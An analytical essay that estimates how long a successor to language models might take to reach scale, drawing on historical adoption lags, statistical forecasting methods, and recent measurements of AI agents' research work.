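The "Age" column alone doesn't show that adoption has sped up. Ages fall from seven years to a few months, but the greatest possible age falls almost as steeply. Of the 36 innovations, 21 date from 2022 to 2024, including eight from 2024, and a 2024 idea in a 2024 model cannot be more than a year old. The longest wait was for warp specialization, which gives different groups of threads on a graphics card different jobs. It came out in February 2014 and went into DeepSeek-V3 almost 11 years later. A 2023 technique that waits that long will not appear in a list like this until 2034.

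The 7.5-year lag for byte-pair encoding also partly reflects how late Meta started the Llama series. Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, and other companies' language models had used byte-pair encoding for years by then.

The growth of the field adds another bias. Barnett worked backwards from finished models, and when researchers publish more each year, a model's builders have more young ideas to choose from than old ones. Suppose the number of new ideas grows by 20% a year and the lags still follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years. The ideas that reach scale in any one year will then have an average age of 1/(ln 1.2 + 1/15), or about four years. Epidemiologists see the same bias in a growing epidemic, when most people who fall ill on a given day were infected recently.

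Some innovations were young because the model's own developer had created them. Five of the 17 in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek introduced one of the five, multi-head latent attention, in the same report as the model that used it, so its lag was zero. It may have been in development for a long time before that, but a lag measured from publication doesn't include that time.

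We could learn little about a successor even from a perfect record of these ages, because nearly all the ideas are small refinements. A company can add RMSNorm to its next model by changing a few lines of code, but replacing the way it trains models is a much bigger decision.

### Hardware, software and publication

Even so, some shortening is probably real. The best reason to think so is that the older ideas were waiting for something that now exists, mainly fast graphics cards. If all the early ideas waited for one event, each lag is the number of years from publication to that event, so an idea published a year later has a lag one year shorter. This is why the lags in the first two rows are 26 and 23 years. A similar idea published in 2009 would have waited about three years.

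A fall like this could happen only once, because ideas published after 2012 didn't have to wait for chips of that kind. Extending the line would give them negative lags. An idea that suits today's chips and software will probably skip one kind of wait that delayed earlier ideas by decades, but forecasters shouldn't expect lags to keep halving. Diffusion models skipped that wait too, and still took seven years to reach scale.

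News of an idea also spreads much faster than it did in 1970, when Linnainmaa's thesis reached almost nobody. Researchers now put papers online months or years before formal publication. Rotary position embedding, a way of representing word positions in a transformer, appeared online in 2021 and in a journal in February 2024. LLaMA 1 used it a year before the journal version. Llama 2 used grouped-query attention five months before the conference that published it. Online publication probably saves a year or two for ideas that would once have waited for a journal, which matters much more when the lag is three years than when it is 26.

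If companies keep their methods secret, rivals have to rediscover them, and the real wait gets longer for everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The measured lag may get shorter, however, because it is about zero for a company that publishes nothing until its product is ready. The successor to language models could have its first paper and its first large-scale success in the same week.

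### AI doing research tasks

If AI systems do part of the research, the time between an idea's first paper and its success at scale may shrink, since much of that time goes into writing code, running experiments and working out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how far this has gone inside one company.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate,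 so the increase can't be attributed to better ability alone.

These success rates are for tasks that somebody had already chosen and described, and they don't measure how much sooner a research project ends. An earlier OpenAI report came a little closer by counting experiments. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so nobody could say how much of the rise was due to agents. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

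The figures also look less impressive if the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with a common extrapolation from benchmarks. The extrapolation implies that by September the best models could finish 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller. But research on an unproven method is likely to resemble the messy internal tasks more than the benchmark.

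Ideas matter more than tasks for a new paradigm, and the evidence about agents' ideas is mostly anecdotal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their edge in ideas.

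Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of research judgement directly. They wrote eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was two.

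Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 and has not accelerated. Models are therefore reaching a given result much sooner, but the best result they can reach is improving at the same pace as before.

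Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, and their problems came with a quick, clear score. When they hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Somebody developing a successor would often lack a scoring method too, because nobody yet knows how to score early progress towards more general AI.

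They also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing new either, so this is not clearly a weakness of AI. A lack of computing power doesn't obviously explain it either. At 40% of its top speed, the chip would perform about 6 × 10^19 FLOP in 40 hours, slightly more than Barnett's total for the experiments in the transformer paper. The more likely explanation is that combining known techniques works better than trying to invent one when the problem is well defined and there is a deadline.

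However, a missing part can be a change to one component of an existing design, as the LSTM's forget gate was. Jaffe and Sherburn would probably have labelled the forget gate "modified". Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions were of that kind, but they then became more common. If this continues, AI could soon be quite good at finding the kind of small fix that some earlier methods lacked for years.

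The broadest measurement, which covers a whole company, is METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

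All of this concerns improvements to language models. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models and concentrated in programming and mathematics. This could even lengthen a successor's lag, because the new method would have to overtake language models that were improving more quickly.

How much AI could shorten a lag depends on what took up the time. If a seven-year lag consisted of five years of research and two years of waiting for a new chip, doubling only the speed of research would cut it to four and a half years. Faster research would not help much if almost nobody worked on the idea for most of those five years, as with diffusion models between 2015 and 2020. AI agents that are cheap to run might help, though, if researchers used them to try old ideas that no person had time for.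 Nobody has measured how often researchers do this.

### What a fair test would need

Testing whether lags are shrinking requires choosing ideas without regard to how they turned out. The proceedings of the main neural network conference go back to 1987, so the test could use past papers. A researcher could take every paper from certain years that proposed a new learning method or network design, define "reached scale" in advance, and trace what became of each method. The list would include methods that failed and methods that may still reach scale.

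The tables above leave out ideas that have not yet reached scale. For example, researchers at Meta published a working image version of LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture in January 2023. If it reaches scale in 2040, its lag will be 17 years, about as long as the LSTM's. A fair list would record it today as "not yet, after almost four years". Statisticians have standard methods for using such incomplete records, mostly from medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends.

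The researcher would then compare ideas at the same age, for instance the share of 1997 papers that had reached scale by 2002 and the share of 2017 papers that had by 2022. In the worked example, where conditions stay constant, both shares would be 28% and no trend would appear. In the real world both shares would be tiny, and the later one might be smaller just because the field publishes far more papers but has room for only a few dominant methods. The researcher would therefore also have to compare how quickly the successful ideas reached scale, counting only those that succeeded within the same number of years.

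The main difficulty is that there are too few successes to compare. The conference published only about 100 to 150 papers a year in its first decade. If one paper in a thousand introduces a method that later dominates, that decade would supply one or two cases. A lower bar, such as use in any of the ten largest training runs of a given year, would supply more, but it would also include many small refinements like RMSNorm, whose lags are probably a poor guide to how long a new paradigm would take.

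## Which past cases resemble a successor to language models

None of the five best-known cases closely resembles a successor to language models. Transformers ran well on existing chips, as a successor probably would, but they changed only the design of the network. Deep reinforcement learning changed how systems learn, but its early successes were nearly all in games. No past method had to replace anything as well funded as today's language models.

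Five factors seem likely to affect how long a method takes to reach scale. A new architecture that can be trained in the old way replaces only one part of a system, whereas a new way of learning may also need new data, tests and training software. A method that runs well on existing chips doesn't have to wait years for new ones to be developed. A method may also be delayed if it needs data or experience that nobody has collected. If the existing method is strong, a new one has to perform better to replace it, and if the new method is meant for general use, it has to be shown to work on many tasks instead of one.

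| Method and lag in years | What was new | Suited the hardware of its time? | Needed new data or experience? | Incumbent | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 26 | Learning rule | Only for small networks | Yes, large labelled collections | Hand-designed features, with little money behind them | General |
| Convolutional networks, 23 to 32 | Architecture | Only for small networks | Yes, labelled photographs | Hand-designed features, with little money behind them | Images |
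| LSTMs, 18 | Architecture | Only for small networks | Some, mainly transcribed speech | Older speech and translation systems, already in products | Speech and text |
| Deep reinforcement learning (TD-Gammon to AlphaGo), 24 | Learning from the results of actions | Only for small networks | Yes, simulated games | Hand-built game programs | Games |
| Transformers, 3 | Architecture | Yes | Little, since the text was already online | LSTMs, already in products | Text, later nearly everything |
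| **A successor** | Probably a training goal or learning rule | Probably | Probably, such as video or the results of actions | Language models, with enormous funding | General |

Several entries in the table are judgement calls, and the last row, for the successor, is a guess. Backpropagation matches the successor on the most features, and its lag was 26 years. But counting matches treats every feature as equally important, and the two differ on hardware, which accounts for much of backpropagation's wait.

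### New designs and new ways of learning

Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer by backpropagation to predict the next word of a translation, just as Sutskever, Vinyals and Le had trained LSTMs three years earlier. Vaswani's team could use the same kind of sentence pairs and the same BLEU test. A company that wanted to switch only had to replace the network and retrain. The transformer's three-year lag may therefore be a poor guide to how long a change in the way systems learn would take.

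Pretraining, which dates from the same period, is a better precedent. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained an LSTM to predict the next word of unlabelled text, then adjusted it for tasks such as classifying film reviews. OpenAI later scaled up a developed form of this method, and GPT-3 appeared five years after Dai and Le's paper. Until then, most language systems had learned each task from its own labelled examples, so pretraining changed what a network learned from as well as how well it did. Pretraining is only a partial match for a successor to language models, because it still relied on backpropagation and human text, and it might not have got so far without the transformer.

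Diffusion models resemble a successor to language models fairly closely, though they are not among the usual five cases. They combined a new training goal, removing noise, with backpropagation, graphics cards and image collections that were already widely available. They also had to beat a popular rival. LeCun's world models would likewise combine a new training goal with existing tools, so diffusion's seven-year lag seems more relevant to them than a lag of three or 26 years. The main difference is that far less money depended on the method diffusion replaced than now depends on language models.

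### Learning from experience outside games

Deep reinforcement learning is the closest precedent for a successor that learns from experience. But a game has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that needs little computing power. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. If a system had to learn a job in which each attempt took an hour, a thousand copies working at once would need nearly seven months to make that many attempts, or 94 years if each attempt took a week.

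A better algorithm would need fewer attempts, and a good world model could replace the missing simulator, so that a system could practise on predictions instead of in the real world. Nobody knows how accurate those predictions would have to be, because a system trained on a flawed simulator tends to learn to exploit its flaws.

The years after AlphaGo are probably more informative than the 24 years before it. By 2016, deep reinforcement learning had fast chips, Google's money and a famous victory, but it didn't spread far beyond games until language models provided a useful starting point. A successor of the same kind could win a famous contest years before people find a second use for it.

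The cases with lags of 18 years or more deserve less weight, because a successor that runs on today's chips would not have to wait for fast graphics cards. But dropping them would leave the forecaster mostly with recent cases, whose lags look short because slower ideas from the same years have not yet reached scale and so are not counted (right truncation).

### The incumbent

AlexNet outperformed image features that specialists had designed by hand, mostly in small research groups, and very little revenue depended on those features. LSTMs were somewhat more entrenched when the transformer replaced them, since Google and Facebook were both using them in their translation services. But replacing an LSTM was cheap, because training the best model in the transformer paper took 672 GPU-hours, which anyone could have rented for perhaps one or two thousand dollars.

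A successor would have to beat language models that already work well, cost tens of millions of dollars or more to pretrain, and attract most of the field's money and researchers. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, described how this favors the transformer in an interview for Potts' *Podcast episode* (2022). Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, collect the computing power and build the systems, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip designers then tailor their hardware to the transformer, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. Rush thought this might be the fastest way to get larger models in the short term but bad for the field in the long term.

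The incumbent also keeps improving while the challenger catches up. Suppose a challenger needs G times as much compute as a language model for the same result, and that each year the challenger becomes b times as efficient and language models become a times as efficient. The challenger draws level after

ln G / ln(b/a) years.

With made-up values of G = 100, b = 6 and a = 2, the challenger would catch up in 4.2 years. It would take 6.6 years if language models improved threefold a year, and 2.6 years if they stopped improving. A challenger that improves more slowly than the incumbent never catches up.

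However, the field needs a successor only if language models stall at something important. In that case a is close to one for those tasks, and investors have a strong reason to fund alternatives. A challenger could also start where language models are weak, such as household robots, and avoid competing with them for years. It would be delayed most by a language model that never becomes generally intelligent but stays profitable enough, and improves steadily enough, that few people want to abandon it.

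Challengers today have a smaller share of the money than past challengers did, but the total is far larger. One per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development would be about $50 million, enough to pretrain a model that was large for the time and vastly more than Krizhevsky's team or the inventors of the transformer needed. Challengers probably have less trouble paying for a first demonstration than for the runs ten and a hundred times larger that would follow.

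### Combining a challenger with the incumbent

A challenger doesn't have to replace the incumbent outright. It can become part of it, and the best recent example is the state-space model. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published an influential version, S4, in 2021. Like an LSTM, it reads a sequence in order and carries forward a summary, h, of fixed size. In its simplest form, the update for each new item x is

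h(new) = A · h(old) + B · x

and the output is C · h, where A, B and C are learned. Because the update only multiplies and adds, without the LSTM's curved functions between steps, a computer can work out the summaries for all positions in parallel during training. That removes the main practical advantage the transformer had over the LSTM. Mamba, a version from 2023, lets the input influence the update, so the model can choose what to remember.

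The appeal of recurrent models is that they need less memory and computation on long passages. A transformer has to keep information about every earlier word, and the work of comparing words with each other grows with the square of the passage's length. A recurrent model keeps a summary of fixed size instead. For a passage of 32,000 word-pieces, a standard attention layer in one seven-billion-weight design needs 512 mebibytes of memory and a comparable recurrent layer needs about one mebibyte, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). But a fixed summary can't hold everything, so purely recurrent models struggle to copy a passage or recall an exact detail. Transformers can do both, but they have trouble keeping track of something that changes at every step.

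A hybrid model combines attention layers with recurrent ones. Merrill and colleagues tested one against Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, where most of them work. To build the hybrid, they replaced three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design closely related to state-space models. They kept the training recipe almost unchanged and trained on up to six trillion word-pieces. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less training text, and predicted web text equally well with 35% less. It was slightly worse at programming after the first stage of training. After the second, it scored higher in every main category, though not on every individual test.

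Those savings make the hybrid about 1.5 to two times as efficient. In 2017 the transformer was probably several dozen times as efficient as the LSTM, which may be why it replaced the LSTM, while recurrent layers have only been added to the transformer. Merrill and colleagues call their results strong evidence in favour of hybrids. They ran the test because the field had not agreed whether hybrids justified the risk and effort of scaling them up, partly because it lacked a controlled comparison at large scale. A gain of this size would be very attractive to a small laboratory but less so to a company whose next training run is very expensive and must not fail, so one such comparison may not settle the question.

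Some companies have nevertheless taken the risk. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 model releases from 14 families. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 were, as were 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to late September. The sample is hand-picked, and "hybrid" here includes models that only mix different kinds of attention, so these figures overstate the spread of recurrent layers.

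In their comparison of 11 leading open models, five have recurrent layers. These include Kimi K3, the largest at 2.8 trillion weights, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers in these five come from linear attention, a related line of work dating from about 2020, rather than directly from S4. Depending on the starting paper, this family of ideas took five or six years to get into some of the largest models, and all 11 models still use some form of attention.

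Adoption can also reverse. The Chinese company MiniMax built hybrid models with recurrent layers, returned to using attention in every layer, and then moved to a mixture of full and selective attention. Dating the success of recurrent layers from MiniMax's first hybrid would have been premature.

Developers can even convert a transformer they have already trained into a model that uses recurrent layers in place of some attention layers. In one approach that Tan and colleagues describe, developers first train recurrent layers to match the internal signals of the attention layers that might be replaced. They then test which attention layers the model depends on most, keep those, and train the converted model a little further. The converted model retains most of what the original learned, so developers avoid much of the training that a new model would need.

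This is a strong reply to the worry about incumbents, but it works best for a challenger that fits into a layer. Recurrent layers take the same inputs as attention layers, produce the same kind of output, and train on the same next-word prediction. Reasoning training could also be added to an existing model. A system that learned mainly by acting in the world might have no obvious place in a language model, though it could perhaps start from one and use its knowledge. The ease of making past hybrids is less relevant to a successor the further it departs from imitation.

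### The Frankle–Rush wager

Rush has a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, on whether the transformer will keep its lead. The code for the bet's website, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), dates from March 2022. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, the proposition is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Frankle bet for the proposition and Rush bet against it.

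Rush was interested in S4 and wanted to believe that someone like Gu, in a laboratory with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new. But Rush had just reviewed five years of work on transformers and concluded that nothing important in their core design had changed. In October 2022, when the bet had more than four years left, Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet."

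With less than four weeks left, that looks right. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 98% chance of yes on an almost identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). The Manifold market, which uses play money, stood at only 64% in April 2026. Part of the gap may come from doubt about whether hybrids count. One commenter asked about them and got no clear answer. Another reported Rush's view that a model made of several specialised sub-networks is still a transformer if the sub-networks are transformers. If Rush also counts hybrids as transformers, Frankle has almost certainly won. Otherwise, the result could depend on the designs of the leading closed models, which developers mostly keep secret.

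If Frankle wins the bet, that would be good evidence that established architectures are hard to replace. It would be weak evidence about a successor to language models, because the bet is about the design of the network. A world model built from transformer layers could replace language models, and Frankle would still win. When Potts asked whether diffusion would count as a different architecture, Rush wasn't sure, since a diffusion model can be made mostly of transformer layers with a different training goal. Reasoning training changed how leading models learn but didn't help Rush's side of the bet. One trader on Manifold sold a "no" position for roughly this reason, expecting researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

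### Ideas that have not scaled

The usual list of cases also suffers from survivorship bias, because it includes only ideas that succeeded. It leaves out ideas that never will, in addition to the ones that right truncation excludes because they will succeed later. Nobody can be certain which kind a missing idea is until it succeeds.

| Method | First working paper | Age in 2026 | Status in 2026 |
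|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking networks trained by backpropagation | 2000 | 26 | Research and low-power chips |
| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | 12 | Not dominant, though a similar memory lookup is central to transformers |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | 9 | No decisive success at large scale |
| State-space models | 2021 | 5 | Partly adopted, mostly through related designs in hybrids |

None of the 11 leading open models in the comparison by Tan and colleagues is a spiking network, a neural Turing machine or a capsule network.

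In 2014, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind introduced the neural Turing machine, a network that learns to read and write a separate table of memory. It learned to copy and sort short sequences from examples alone, and a 2016 version could plan routes on a map of the London Underground. To find something in memory, it compares a key with every row of the table and turns the scores into proportions, much as a transformer's attention does. This lookup method, which other researchers also developed, is now widely used, but the neural Turing machine itself has never had a decisive success.

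Capsule networks began even more promisingly. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton reported in 2017 that theirs misread only 0.25% of MNIST digits. It replaced units that each output one number with small groups that output several, which were supposed to represent an object's parts and how they fit together. Hooker suggested that unsuitable chips might have held capsules back, and in 2018 they might have looked like convolutional networks in 1990. But Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, found that the trained networks did not contain the hierarchy of parts they were designed to learn. They concluded that the design most likely could not scale beyond toy examples. If they are right, better hardware would not have helped.

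Units in a spiking network communicate through all-or-nothing pulses, which Minsky raised as an objection to Werbos. These pulses are awkward for backpropagation because a small change in a weight usually doesn't affect whether a unit fires. In 2000, Sander Bohte and colleagues avoided this problem in a small network by adjusting the timing of the pulses. Spiking networks could save a lot of energy on specialised chips, and Intel built a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons in 2024. They run less well on ordinary graphics cards, a hardware problem that a successor built on today's chips would avoid.

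Including such cases means asking whether an idea will reach scale at all, as well as how long it will take. Let p be the chance that an idea ever reaches scale, and F(t) the share of successful ideas that do so within t years. The chance that an idea reaches scale within t years is then p · F(t). A list of successful ideas can be used to estimate F but not p. If p were 30%, and the lags of successful ideas followed the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 15 years, then 49% of successful ideas would reach scale within ten years, but only 15% of all ideas would.

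The longer an idea waits, the more likely it is to be a failure. After t years without success, the chance that it will ever succeed is

p · (1 − F(t)) / (1 − p · F(t)).

Under the same assumptions, that chance falls from 30% at publication to 16% after 12 years, the age of the neural Turing machine, and to 7% after 26 years. But the formula would also have given convolutional networks only a 10% chance in 2009, 20 years after LeCun's postcode network and three years before AlexNet. It doesn't count useful results, and by 2009 convolutional networks had already read millions of cheques. Such results are probably a better guide than age, although they did not show how soon the takeover would come.

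Nobody has a good estimate of p. We cannot estimate it from four well-known disappointments and a handful of winners, because most failed ideas were never prominent enough for people to remember. The value must be tiny for an ordinary paper proposing a new method. It is surely much higher for an idea with a famous advocate, a company and early results, such as LeCun's, but perhaps still well below one.

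This matters more for forecasting whether one candidate will reach scale than for forecasting whether any successor will. If five candidates each had an independent 15% chance of reaching scale within ten years, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. But their chances are unlikely to be independent. If all five needed the same missing advance, such as an efficient way to practise tasks outside games, they would tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds might be much closer to 15%.

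## Turning past lags into a forecast

The five well-known lags of 26, 23, 18, 2.3 and 2.9 years give a central estimate of about nine years for the next one. But five cases are too few for a precise forecast, and the same calculation gives only an even chance that the next lag will fall between about 3.5 and 25 years. If somebody still has to discover the idea, the total wait is longer and even less certain.

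### Estimating the lag

A lag can't be shorter than zero but it can be very long, so slow cases pull up the mean, which here is 14.4 years. Statisticians often describe such quantities with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. A lag twice as long as the typical one is then as likely as a lag half as long. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) uses the same distribution for software overruns.

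The natural logarithms of the five lags are 3.26, 3.14, 2.89, 0.83 and 1.06. Their average is 2.24, which converts back to e^2.24, or about 9.4 years. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average, is 1.19, so a typical lag differs from the central estimate of 9.4 years by a factor of about 3.3.

A range for the next lag has to allow for two things: the next case will vary as past cases did, and five cases give only a rough idea of the true average and spread. The formula in NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual from the US standards agency, covers both:

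average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of past cases. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution to account for estimating the spread from a small sample. With five cases, t is 0.74 for a 50% chance, so the range is 2.24 ± 0.96 in logarithms, or 3.6 to 24 years. For an 80% chance, t is 1.53 and the range is 1.3 to 69 years. Treating the average and spread as exactly known would give an 80% range of 2 to 43 years, which is far too confident.

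The same method gives a 42% chance that the next lag will be seven years or less, as it was for diffusion models.

NIST warns that the formula is unreliable for small samples if the data don't follow the assumed curve. These lags may well not follow it, since they form two groups with nothing between three and 18 years. Ranking the lags by length provides a check that doesn't assume a curve. If the next lag comes from the same distribution as the past five, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking. So it has a one-in-six chance (17%) of being longer than 26 years and the same chance of being shorter than 2.3 years. The log-normal calculation gives 24% for the longer case and 17% for the shorter, which is close enough to suggest that the shape of the curve isn't the main problem.

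The choice of lags makes a bigger difference. The next table repeats the calculation with other defensible choices.

| Lags used | Central estimate (years) | 50% range | 80% range | Chance of 7 years or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five lags above | 9.4 | 3.6–24 | 1.3–69 | 42% |
| Earliest defensible start dates: 42, 32, 24, 27 and 6 | 22 | 12–41 | 6–79 | 12% |
| The two cases ending in AlexNet merged: 24.5, 18, 2.3 and 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.6–21 | 0.8–69 | 49% |
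| AlphaGo counted from TD-Gammon: 26, 23, 18, 24 and 2.9 | 15 | 7–32 | 3–71 | 25% |
| The original five, plus diffusion models (7) and reasoning training (2) | 7.2 | 3–17 | 1.3–41 | 49% |

The earliest start dates are those of Linnainmaa's thesis, the neocognitron, Hochreiter's thesis, Watkins's Q-learning and Bahdanau's attention paper. Using them more than doubles the central estimate, to 22 years. Merging the AlexNet cases instead lowers the estimate to 7.4 years, because it removes one of the long lags. It also widens the 80% range, so that the top is 87 times the bottom, compared with 54 times for the original five cases.

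Right truncation probably makes all these estimates somewhat low for ideas in general. But they are too high for a successor that suits today's chips, because the older methods couldn't scale until graphics cards were available. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Nine years is a reasonable central estimate for an idea that eventually succeeds, but so is any figure from seven to 15.

### Estimating the discovery wait

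In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a discovery. The transformer was nine years old, so he put the median wait for an equally revolutionary idea at nine more years, with a 25% chance that it would come within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median was 16 years, with a 25% chance that it would come within five.

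These figures follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the interval between one advance and the next. Let T be the years since the last advance and t the years until the next. The fraction of the interval that has already passed, T/(T + t), is then equally likely to be anything between zero and one. The wait is at most t years if that fraction is at least T/(T + t), so

P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

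Setting this probability to one half gives t = T, and setting it to one quarter gives t = T/3. These are nine and three years for the transformer, and 16 and 5.3 years for deep learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the same formula to the growth of AI capabilities. If the trend has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance like the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 81.

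The astrophysicist Richard Gott thought of this argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969 and predicted that the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes a larger test, in which Gott predicted how long the 44 plays then on Broadway would run. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But those ranges are very wide. The 95% range for the arrival of a successor to the transformer would run from 12 weeks to 351 years.

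The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that the rule lacks the universal predictive power Gott claimed for it. A 2008 follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains that the rule strictly holds when we know that something is in progress but not how old it is. Once we know its age, the right prediction depends on how much longer other things lasted after reaching that age. We know the transformer's age, so this objection applies to Alexander's estimate.

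Ord is more favourable to the formula but finds a similar limit to its use. The formula also follows, approximately, if an advance has a constant but unknown chance of arriving each year. The longer the advance takes to arrive, the more likely it is that this chance is low. But the estimate works best when age is the only relevant information, and other methods can be more accurate when more is known. In AI, forecasters know much more, including the dates of earlier advances and how quickly the field has grown.

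### Which advances to count

The nine years depend on treating the transformer as the last advance of the right size. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive a formula that can use several past events. If S events have occurred in the T years since the first of them, the chance of no further event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With one event, this is the same as Lindy's law. The table applies it to different selections from Alexander's list of landmarks.

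| Advances counted | Years since the first | 25% chance within (years) | 50% chance within (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 16 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967), deep learning and the transformer | 59 | 5.9 | 15 |

The median ranges from two to 16 years, and the data don't establish which row is right. The top row deserves the least trust. Sevilla and Erdil caution that their rule does badly when there is reason to expect a long wait but the record so far is short. Reasoning models are also a new stage on top of language models, so another advance of that size might not produce a successor.

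The problem with the deep learning row is that its start date, 2010, comes decades after the main ideas were published. A forecaster who assumed a 16-year wait for "another deep learning" and then added a nine-year lag would count some years twice. Counting from the 1986 backpropagation paper instead gives a median wait of 40 years. The transformer row is the best of the five for estimating a discovery wait, because its start date, 2017, is the year the idea was published.

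### Whether Lindy's law is an upper bound

Alexander calls the Lindy estimate a useful upper bound because the field has grown so much. His reasoning is easiest to see if the rule counts effort instead of years. An older Open Philanthropy forecast of AGI counted both, treating time, researcher-years and computing power as attempts that might have succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate. The total effort since 2017 would then equal 4.4 years of work at today's rate, and the field would match it in the next 3.2 years. The median wait for a discovery would fall from nine years to 3.2, and the 25% point from three years to 1.3.

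That assumes the next idea takes no more effort than the last. Alexander grants that ideas may get harder to find, but argues that growth in the number of researchers usually compensates, keeping the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems are starting to contribute, Alexander expects the next advance sooner than the rule predicts. An earlier advance seems more likely than not, but nobody has measured how much harder the ideas have become. "Upper bound" is also too strong a term for a median, since the rule implies that half of all waits will be longer.

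Choices like these can change a forecast a lot. Open Philanthropy found that plausible settings gave anywhere from a 1% to an 18% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Those figures are now badly out of date, but a forecast of the wait for a discovery is also sensitive to such choices.

### Adding the two waits

The median discovery wait is nine years, and the median lag is 9.4 years. If the two waits are independent, the median total time to a successor is about 27 years. This is longer than the sum of the two medians, about 18 years, because long delays are possible.

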